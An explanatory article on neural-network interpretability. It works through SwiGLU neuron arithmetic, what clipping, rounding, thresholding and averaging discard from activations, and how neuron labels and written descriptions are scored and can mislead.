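# Neuron Activations, Attributions and Summaries: How Faithfully They Describe What a Network Computes

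## What does a neuron do in a forward pass, and what counts as a summary of it?

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each containing many units called neurons. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, during which every neuron takes a value, called its activation, that later layers use in their calculations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have long considered activations a natural thing to study.

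A language model produces far too many activations for anyone to read. Qwen3-8B, an open model of modest size, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all, according to *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of what happens when each neuron's activation is raised or lowered. Each neuron takes a new value at every token (a word or piece of a word), so a text of a thousand tokens produces about 442 million activations. Researchers therefore read summaries, which can be a rounded value, the texts on which a neuron fired hardest, a sentence describing the neuron, a score for its part in an answer, or a heat map. The activations are the exact numbers the network calculated with, so error comes from the summary, whose maker has to choose what to leave out.

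### From input to activation

The simplest neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which sum to 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is exactly 0. The next layer receives the same 0 it would have received if the sum had been −0.01. A summary can therefore omit the difference between those sums without losing any information that was available to later layers.

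Image networks commonly use convolution, in which a small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces a value at each position. The grid of values from one filter is called a channel. Feucht and Bau mostly use "neuron" to mean the whole filter, while other researchers use it for one position in the grid. In what follows, a neuron in an image network is one channel at one position, so a channel's average over the image is already a summary.

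Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes it as a kind of memory or communication channel that the network's blocks read from and write to. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, work on one token at a time.

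Older MLP neurons had the ReLU form above. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried replacing it with gated forms, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two results. One of these forms, SwiGLU, lowered a test model's log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 1.677 to 1.636 with the same amount of computation. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among the models that use SwiGLU.

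A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors and one output vector, all fixed once training ends. The dot product of the token's vector (after a rescaling step) with one reading vector is the gate. The dot product with the other is the up value. Then:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

output = activation × output vector

The block adds that output to the residual stream, along with the outputs of all its other neurons. SiLU resembles a smoothed ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

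### Two cases by hand

Suppose the gate is 3 and the up value is −2. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, SiLU(3) is 3/1.05, or about 2.86. Multiplying by −2 gives an activation of about −5.7. The neuron fires strongly, but because its activation is negative, it subtracts about 5.7 times its output vector from the residual stream.

Now suppose the gate is −0.5 and the up value is −4. SiLU(−0.5) is −0.5/2.65, or about −0.19. Multiplying by −4 gives an activation of about +0.76, which is positive because both factors are negative. The neuron adds a modest amount of the same vector it subtracted before.

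*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) gives a decomposition that shows how these numbers affect a prediction. It writes the output of an MLP block as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. Every word in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its dot product with the neuron's fixed vector gives a static score for how much the neuron favours that word. If the prediction is read directly from the residual stream, the neuron multiplies the word's weight by e^(activation × static score), before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. The table uses a static score of 0.5.

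| Gate | SiLU(gate) | Up | Activation | Change in the word's score | Word's weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | −2.86 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | −4 | +0.76 | +0.38 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.03 | +0.75 | +0.38 | 1.46 |

The sign determines whether the word gains or loses, and the size determines by how much. Recording only whether the neuron fired strongly or weakly would miss that the first two rows have opposite effects, and recording only the sign would miss a sevenfold difference in strength.

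In the bottom row, the gate and the up value are both positive, and their product is almost exactly the same as when both were negative. Later layers receive only the product, so the two cases have practically the same effect on them. Explaining what activated the neuron requires the gate and the up value separately.

The sign of an activation also has meaning only in relation to the neuron's output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing both the up reading vector and the output vector flips the activation's sign but leaves what the block adds unchanged. A negative activation is therefore not evidence that a neuron is "off" or is suppressing something.

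The case with two negatives occurs in real models. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the open model OLMo-7B over 20 million tokens and recorded each neuron's activations separately for the four combinations of gate and up signs. One neuron in the final layer has an output vector that matches the word "again", while both of its reading vectors point away from "again". Its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48. The positive extreme occurs when both values are positive, and they found no obvious pattern in the texts behind such cases. The negative extreme occurs when the gate is positive and the up value is negative, by far the most frequent combination at 67.7% of the total, and there the next word tends to be an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". When both values are negative, the activation never exceeds 1.58, but the pattern is clear, with "again" often the right next word,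 as after "once". Because both reading vectors point away from "again", a residual stream that already leans towards "again" makes both dot products negative. Their product is positive, so the neuron adds more "again". These activations are too small for any of the texts to appear in a list of the neuron's largest activations.

### Three different questions

People who ask what a neuron does may mean any of three questions, and a correct answer to one can be badly wrong for another.

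One way to summarize a neuron is by what makes it fire. Neuroscientists call the pattern of input that drives a cell its receptive field, and the term also applies to neurons in a network. A gated neuron's receptive field has two parts. When the gate is well above zero, SiLU(gate) is nearly equal to the gate, so the activation is close to gate × up. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strong positive activations then come from inputs along the sum of the gate and up vectors, and strong negative ones from inputs along the up vector minus the gate vector. Because these two directions are roughly at right angles, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

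A neuron can also be summarized by what it adds to the layers after it. On a given token, its direct contribution is exactly its activation times its output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated subjects, but its output promotes the same name for both. An automatically written description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so its contribution points in the opposite direction to its output vector.

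The remaining question is what would change if the neuron had taken a different value. The output vector gives only part of the answer, because every later layer takes the altered residual stream as input and may amplify the change, cancel it or be unaffected by it. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment on a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Setting a single "snow" unit to zero cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%, a figure nobody could have calculated from the unit's activations alone.

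Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use two terms from neuroscience, the receptive field and the projective field, the second of which covers everything a unit drives downstream. In their account, activations reflect only the receptive field. In an image classifier whose activations ReLU prevents from being negative, they found that a highly active unit can still push against the network's answer, and that the activation map doesn't show this.

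### Gradient, baseline and ablation

Studies of what would change if a neuron's activation were different often use three tools. To explain them, we take the word from the table, assume its score is 7.14 when the neuron's activation is −5.7, and ignore the later layers for now.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves from its current value. Here it equals the static score, 0.5. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all neurons, and this efficiency is much of their appeal.

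A baseline is the value we compare the neuron's activation with to measure its effect. Against a baseline of 0, the neuron moved the word's score by −5.7 × 0.5, or about −2.9. If its usual activation is −4 and we use that as the baseline, it moved the score by only −1.7 × 0.5, or about −0.9. Both figures are correct for their baselines. Formulas for contribution use some combination of activation, gradient and baseline.

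In ablation, the experimenter measures a neuron's effect without a formula, by replacing its activation (with zero, for instance) and rerunning the rest of the network. In the example, the score rises from 7.14 to 10, which agrees with the gradient calculation because the example is linear. Real networks are nonlinear, so a gradient measured at one activation value can be misleading about the effect of a large change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many laboratories, therefore treats gradient methods as first-order approximations that are sometimes poor.

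The replacement can also come from another input, which then serves as the baseline. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of inserting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry the difference between the countries. Swapping activations that carry what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, doesn't change the answer, however much the network depends on them.

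### Which summary bears on which question

| Summary | Question it bears on | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded, clipped or thresholded activation | What makes the neuron fire | Exact size, small values, often the sign |
| Top examples | What makes it fire | Every weaker activation, and all effects |
| Description written from top examples | What makes it fire | The same, plus whatever the wording misses |
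| Words favoured by the output vector | What it adds | When and how strongly it fires, and what later layers do |
| Contribution score | What would change, by estimate | The path of the effect, and any other baseline |
| Contribution map | What would change, by estimate, position by position | The same, plus detail lost in adding up and colouring |
| Result of an ablation | What would change, by measurement | Every replacement value except the one tried |

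This sorting is approximate. Some contribution scores measure only the output vector's direct effect on the prediction, so they belong with summaries of what the neuron adds.

A summary can be called faithful only with respect to a stated question. It is faithful if a person relying on it reaches the same answer to that question as a person who runs the network and checks. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to written descriptions of neurons. In the input test, a language model used the description to write some sentences that should activate the neuron and others that should not. The description passed if the first set produced the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers forced the neuron to high values while the model generated text, and a judge had to pick that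 text out of three sets using only the description. The tests covered 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions made from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% for descriptions made from the words the output vector promotes, but the descriptions made from those words did better on the output test.

An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks were never trained, so an account of what they learned cannot be right.

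A small rise in average prediction error is weak evidence that the discarded activations did nothing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from each forward pass of a Qwen model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. By that measure, a record of the strongest 8% is nearly faithful. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, zeroed only the negative inputs to the activation function in a selected group of neurons. For these inputs, the function outputs small negative values, where ReLU would output zero. Scores on grammar tests dropped sharply, while scores on other tasks fell less. The two experiments do not conflict, because they removed different things.

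## What is lost when an activation is clipped, rounded, thresholded or averaged?

Some clipping happens inside the network, as when ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a summary loses nothing by recording the result. A researcher who applies a similar step afterwards, to make activations easier to plot or to show to a language model, produces numbers that the network never used. Whether this matters depends on the step and on the question the researcher is trying to answer.

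A hypothetical neuron has activations of −5, 0.2, 8 and 40 on four tokens, and 40 is the largest activation ever recorded for it. A value of 40 is unusual. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) plotted activations in BERT and LLaMA-2 models over 1,000 prompts and found that most lie within ±10.

| Step | Result on the four tokens | Order | Sign | Size | Position | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
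| Sigmoid | 0.007, 0.55, 0.9997, 1 | Kept | Only as above or below 0.5 | Lost at both ends | Kept | In theory |
| Tanh | −0.9999, 0.20, 0.9999998, 1 | Kept | Kept | Lost at both ends | Kept | In theory |
| Dropping negatives | 0, 0.2, 8, 40 | Kept among positives | Lost | Kept among positives | Kept | Only for positives |
| Dividing by the maximum | −0.125, 0.005, 0.2, 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept within the neuron | Kept | Yes, with the maximum |
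| Rounding to 0 to 10 | 0, 0, 2, 10 | Kept, with ties | Lost | Coarse | Kept | No |
| Threshold at 30 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Two groups only | Lost | Lost | Kept | No |
| Maximum over tokens | 40 | Lost | That of one token | That of one token | Lost | No |
| Mean over tokens | 10.8 | Lost | Cancels out | Blended | Lost | No |

### From the sigmoid to the threshold

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which can look like the probability that the neuron is "on". In exact arithmetic, it preserves the order of activations and can be inverted. But the sigmoid of 40 is only about 4 × 10^(−18) below 1, so a computer using standard 64-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1, and the original activation can't be recovered. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, even the sigmoid of 8 rounds to 1, so activations of 8 and 40 become identical. Tanh ranges from −1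 to 1 and so keeps the sign, but it flattens even sooner. It maps −5 and 8 to almost exactly −1 and 1, so they look equally strong despite their different magnitudes.

Dropping negative activations loses no information if the neuron has a ReLU, which never outputs negative values. In a gated neuron, it removes real effects. For example, the Llama neuron described earlier promotes "John" when its activation is negative.

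Dividing by the maximum puts neurons with different ranges on one scale. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) does this because a maximum of 1 in one neuron may matter as much to later layers as a maximum of 10 in another. It divides by the largest absolute value and leaves zero unchanged, because a negative activation can represent a different feature from a positive one, often its opposite.

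The 0 to 10 scale goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of scale, on which negative values become 0, the neuron's maximum becomes 10, and everything else becomes a whole number in between. For our neuron, each step on the scale represents 4 units of activation. The −5 and any positive activation below 2 become 0, and anything between 6 and 10 becomes 2.

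The scores also depend on one extreme value. If a search through more text found an activation of 400, the same four tokens would score 0, 0, 0 and 1, even though the network had not changed.

A signed scale avoids part of this loss. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that automatically describes groups of neurons, divides contributions by the largest absolute value and rounds them to whole numbers on a scale from −10 to 10. Applied to our activations instead, this scale would give −1, 0, 2 and 10.

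A threshold keeps the least information per token. The neuron was active on one token with the cut-off at 30, and on two with the cut-off at 5. Researchers usually set the cut-off at the same percentile of each neuron's activations, so every neuron counts as "active" equally often, including one that barely affects anything.

### Maximum or mean?

To rank whole texts or images by how strongly a neuron responds, a researcher needs one number for each, such as the maximum or mean activation, but neither shows which token was responsible. The maximum captures brief, strong positive responses but ignores strong negative ones. A text with activations of −60 and 5 has a maximum of 5. The mean includes every token, but positive and negative values cancel, and the result depends on the text's length. Adding 96 tokens with zero activation after our four would leave the maximum at 40 but lower the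 mean from 10.8 to 0.43.

In an image network, whether the mean or the maximum better summarizes a channel's grid of activations depends on what the next layer does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use the mean. They worked mostly on the last convolutional layer, and in ResNet image classifiers the network averages each of that layer's grids and passes only the means to the next layer. The maximum would be misleading there. In a 7 by 7 grid, a channel with 40 at one position and zero elsewhere has the same maximum as a channel with 40 everywhere, but the next layer receives about 0.8 from the first and 40 from the second. In earlier layers position still matters, and Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method explains those layers less well because it ignores position.

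### Putting the squashed values back

We can see what a step has lost by replacing the network's real activations with the squashed values. With the static score of 0.5 from the earlier example, and again leaving out later layers, each activation changes the word's score by half its own value.

| Value put back | Token 1 (−5) | Token 2 (0.2) | Token 3 (8) | Token 4 (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | −2.5 | +0.1 | +4 | +20 |
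| Sigmoid | +0.003 | +0.275 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tanh | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Negatives dropped | 0 | +0.1 | +4 | +20 |
| 0 to 10 score | 0 | 0 | +1 | +5 |
| 0 to 10 score, times 4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +20 |
| Threshold at 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mean on every token | +5.4 | +5.4 | +5.4 | +5.4 |

The real activations of 8 and 40 have effects on the word's score that differ fivefold. Because the model exponentiates scores, they multiply the word's weight by about 55 on the third token and about 485 million on the fourth. After the sigmoid, the weight is multiplied by 1.65 on both tokens. The sigmoid also changes the first token's effect on the word's score from negative to slightly positive.

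Multiplying the 0 to 10 scores by 4 restores the original activations here only because 8 is exactly a fifth of 40. An activation of 9.9 would also come back as 8. Any such test needs some rescaling. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced real activations with ones predicted from a description, they first fitted a multiplier and an offset.

### When squashing is harmless

Applying a sigmoid or dividing by the maximum preserves the order of a neuron's activations, so the list of top examples stays the same, apart from ties created by limited precision. A threshold is enough to detect whether something is present, provided that the neuron's high and low activations separate the two cases. But no step in the table is safe for every purpose, and four common uses give wrong results.

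Dividing each neuron's activations by its maximum to put them on a 0 to 10 scale discards information needed to compare neurons. Suppose two neurons have maximum activations of 40 and 4, and each has a static score of 0.5, meaning that it adds 0.5 to a word's score per unit of activation. Both neurons reach 10 on the scale, but at that point the first raises the word's score by 20 and the second by 2. Their effects would be equal, as the scale implies, only if the second neuron's static score were 5. Static scores depend on the neurons' output vectors, so they cannot be determined from the activations alone.

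Squashing activations before adding them up can reverse which total is larger. A hundred activations of 0.2 sum to 20, half as much as a single activation of 40. After a sigmoid, the hundred weak activations sum to 55 and the strong one becomes 1. Even a hundred activations of zero would sum to 50, since the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The 0 to 10 scale instead understates the hundred weak activations, giving them a total of zero.

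Squashing an activation also distorts any gradient taken through it. Someone who wants to know which input words drove a neuron might take the gradient of the activation's sigmoid instead of the activation itself. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.2, about 0.0003 at 8, and practically zero at 40, so the words behind the strongest activation would seem not to matter. Rounding and thresholding are worse, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

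Correlation, the last of the four, is a popular way to score descriptions of neurons, but a few large activations can dominate it. This problem is easier to see once we know how researchers label neurons and check the labels.

### Labelling neurons by overlap

Network Dissection, a 2017 method for labelling neurons in image networks, relies on thresholded activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) describe in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. The method collects a channel's activations at every position of every image in a dataset and sets the threshold so that the top 0.5% exceed it. It then stretches each grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the areas above the threshold. People have already outlined the objects, colours and materials in these images. For each of these concepts, the method computes the intersection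 over union (IoU), which is the area that the neuron and the concept share divided by the area that either of them covers. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label.

Stretching a grid of activations to the size of the input image makes the result look more precise than it is. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid in a ResNet18 is 7 by 7, so each activation spreads over about a thousand pixels.

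The fixed threshold also limits the score. If sky covers 5% of pixels and the neuron's top 0.5% all fall on sky, the IoU is only 0.5/5, or 0.1. In the ResNet18 that La Rosa and colleagues studied, the labels from Network Dissection had an average IoU of 0.05. A successor method that joins up to three concepts with AND, OR and NOT reached 0.08, but longer formulas can raise the score artificially.

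Changing the activation threshold changes the labels neurons receive. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered it in stages from the top 0.5% of activations to the top half, colour labels became more common and object labels less common. They argue that the larger areas marked at lower thresholds can't fully explain this, because colours and objects have similar average areas in the dataset.

### Activations below the top

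La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and labelled each range separately, instead of choosing one threshold. Some neurons became more specific as activations rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly narrow contexts. Another was labelled with windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Of the 128 neurons they inspected by hand, about 85% had unrelated labels across the five ranges, whereas earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgments are subjective.

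To find out whether the network uses the lower ranges, they masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed in 9.7% of cases for the lowest range and in 11.6% to 13.8% for the other four. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed the prediction in 12.9% of cases. The middle ranges clearly matter, but the top 0.5% contains fewer activations than a whole range, so each of them probably counts for more.

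The lowest range also shows a weakness of overlap scores. Its labels had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Yet 93% of the lowest ranges had generic labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the researchers found the same kind of label in every range of untrained networks. Large areas easily overlap with common colours, so a high IoU is weak evidence that a neuron has learned a concept unless the score is well above what a random network would get for an area of that size. In a network whose activations can be negative, the generic labels appeared mainly in the middle range, around zero.

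In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human outlines with those of a model that can outline any concept a user names. Across 512 neurons, the average IoU again fell from 0.21 in the lowest range to 0.08 in the highest, so the pattern doesn't come from the human outlines.

Oikarinen and Weng found a similar split in a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that use only the top activations miss the response to dog-like animals.

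In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove one topic at a time from a language model's abilities. Their "neurons" are single numbers in the hidden state passed between layers, not MLP neurons. For each topic, they calculated the band of values within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, then set a number to zero only if it fell in that band. In Llama-3.2-3B, on a news classification task, accuracy on the target topic fell by about 93 percentage points, the same as when they zeroed the numbers regardless of value. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points instead of 66, so some of those topics' activations must have been outside the band. But a loss of 48 points is still severe, so the topics' ranges evidently overlap a lot.

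### Which scores notice a wrong label?

IoU is one of many scores for how well a label fits a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 of them, starting with a small example. A neuron activates on pets, and the dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of the neuron's active images that fit the label, is a perfect 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron, is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU is 1 only for "pet", with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

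They turned this into two tests. The missing labels test takes the correct concept for a neuron and randomly deletes about half of its positive labels. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many. Either change makes the concept a worse match, so a sound score should fall. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001.

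The data covered eight settings, with neurons from final and hidden layers and other units trained to detect known concepts. The images came from ImageNet, Places365 (scenes) and CUB200 (birds), and the text from OpenWebText. The researchers also ran both tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives results for the real networks.

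| Score | Noticed missing labels | Noticed extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC (how well the label separates active from inactive inputs) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails |
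| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Three other scores passed: F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two had inconclusive results.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears on 8 of 10,000 tokens and the neuron activates on exactly those 8, deleting 4 of the labels lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9996. Adding 8 wrong labels instead lowers it to 0.9992. Both changes are too small to count, whereas IoU drops to 0.5 each time. The difference in mean activation also barely changes when labels are missing, because the 4 active tokens that lost their labels are averaged with 9,992 inactive ones. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, described earlier, also compares average activations, so a description that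 is correct but too narrow could pass it.

Sampling can make an otherwise sound score unreliable. Bills and colleagues calculated correlation on samples with many top activations, which saves money because a language model has to process each example. In the version Oikarinen and colleagues tested, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% and 25 were random. If the concept is rare, the 25 random inputs almost never include a wrongly labeled one, so the score stays the same.

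Real descriptions don't go wrong at random, but the results were essentially identical when Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with true broader categories instead of random additions. They still treat passing the test as a minimum requirement. They also checked whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose correct concept was known. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. They suggest that IoU trails because thresholding discards useful information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

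Because correlation uses the sizes of activations, a few large ones can dominate it. On our four tokens, a description that predicts 1 for the last token and 0 for the rest has a correlation of 0.96 with the real activations, even though it does not distinguish between the other three. A description that predicts −5, 0.2 and 8 exactly but gives 0 for the last token scores 0.17. Rank correlation would limit the influence of the last token's activation of 40, but it scored lowest in the comparison, at 0.09. Most inputs neither activate a neuron nor contain its concept, and their order largely determines the rank correlation.

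## Can a neuron's strongest activations, or a written description, stand in for all of them?

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the network over a large body of text and read the ten or twenty passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Then they, or a language model, write a sentence about what the passages have in common. Twenty passages from a text of a million tokens show twenty peaks and omit almost everything else the neuron did, and the sentence omits even more. Whether that matters depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour and influence lies near the peaks, and researchers were still debating this in late 2026.

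### The same neuron on different texts

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron's top examples can change completely with the dataset. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The paper treated each number as a neuron, although the numbers come from the final hidden state rather than an MLP block. In 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In online novels, the top sentences described people pulling a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the neuron and no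 reason to doubt it.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, the patterns changed from one dataset to the next, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The annotators also saw top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. Both found a pattern in 27 of those 33 sets, about the same rate as for neurons.

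Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the four datasets apart. The Quora questions furthest out in a direction and the sentences furthest out among those taken from novels therefore come from different areas, each with its own theme.

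A neuron's top examples from a dataset may not activate it strongly. In one comparison, the ranges of a neuron's ten highest activations on two different datasets overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top example from one dataset activated the neuron less than every top example from the other.

Only a few trends held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Such a trend appeared in 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% of pairs showed one in both. If trends in the two datasets were independent, about 6% of pairs would show one in both by chance.

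Researchers have more reason to expect a meaning from an MLP neuron than from a single number in a hidden state, because the neuron has its own nonlinearity. The illusion may therefore be weaker for MLP neurons, but a list of a neuron's strongest activations on one kind of text is still no evidence about how it activates on other kinds.

### Scoring a description by simulation

The OpenAI project that introduced the 0 to 10 scale in 2023 automated both the writing and checking of descriptions. It produced descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as follows.

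1. Run GPT-2 XL over a large amount of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 some passages on which the neuron fired hardest, with the rounded activations beside the tokens, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a simulator, which is also a language model, the description and ten passages without their activations. Five of the passages contain top activations and five are random. The simulator predicts an activation for every token.
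4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relation.

The simulator's only information about the neuron is the description, so a high correlation means that the description carries information about where the neuron fires. But the predicted activations can still be the wrong size. Predictions of 0, 1 and 2 correlate perfectly with activations of 0, 20 and 40, and also with activations of 0, 0.02 and 0.04, even though the first neuron could dominate the network's output while the second barely affects it.

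Such samples work poorly for rare concepts, as described earlier, and especially poorly with only ten passages. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that covers the years 2000 and 2001. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that one of the five random passages reveals the mistake is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the wrong description gets a perfect score.

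Even when the mistake shows up, it lowers the correlation only a little. Suppose each passage has 50 tokens, the neuron fires equally hard on one "2000" in each of the five top passages, and a single "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. The simulator is right on 499 of the 500 tokens, and the correlation is still about 0.91.

Huang and colleagues therefore started their test from each description rather than from a sample of text. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each one, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. The 300 neurons they tested came from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the project.

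On average, only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fit the description. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A description's original score barely correlated with its results on these tests (−0.1), although this is partly because all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

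The test counts any activation above zero as firing, which is harsh in one respect. The OpenAI project claimed only that its best descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", so some of the text that didn't fit may have produced weak activations that the descriptions weren't meant to cover. This doesn't explain the failure on "Thursday", which fits the description but left the neuron at or below zero. Raising the cut-off wouldn't remove failures of that kind and could add more.

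Huang and colleagues tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions do better together than one alone by fitting a small classifier to their activations. With 16 neurons, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a single neuron. But with 16 neurons chosen at random from the same layer, it reached 0.69. A classifier can apparently detect these concepts from almost any small group of neurons, so its success with the matching ones is only weak evidence for their descriptions.

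Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the neurons in the way the descriptions implied. In one of their examples, the model is given "The year after 2023 is" and should answer 2024. The experimenter replaces the activation of a "years" neuron with its value from a run with a word such as "college" in place of the year. If the network relies on that neuron for the concept of a year, it should stop answering correctly. Huang and colleagues found little or no such effect for the neurons they tested.

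That result rules out the strong claim that one neuron determines the answer by itself. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a neuron is one contributor among many. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### How much lies in the strongest activations?

Findings like these helped shift researchers' attention from neurons to learned features, which a second model extracts from the activations of many neurons at once. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that this shift was a mistake. Cammarata started the OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure, but now thinks that most neurons in modern models are interpretable with better tools.

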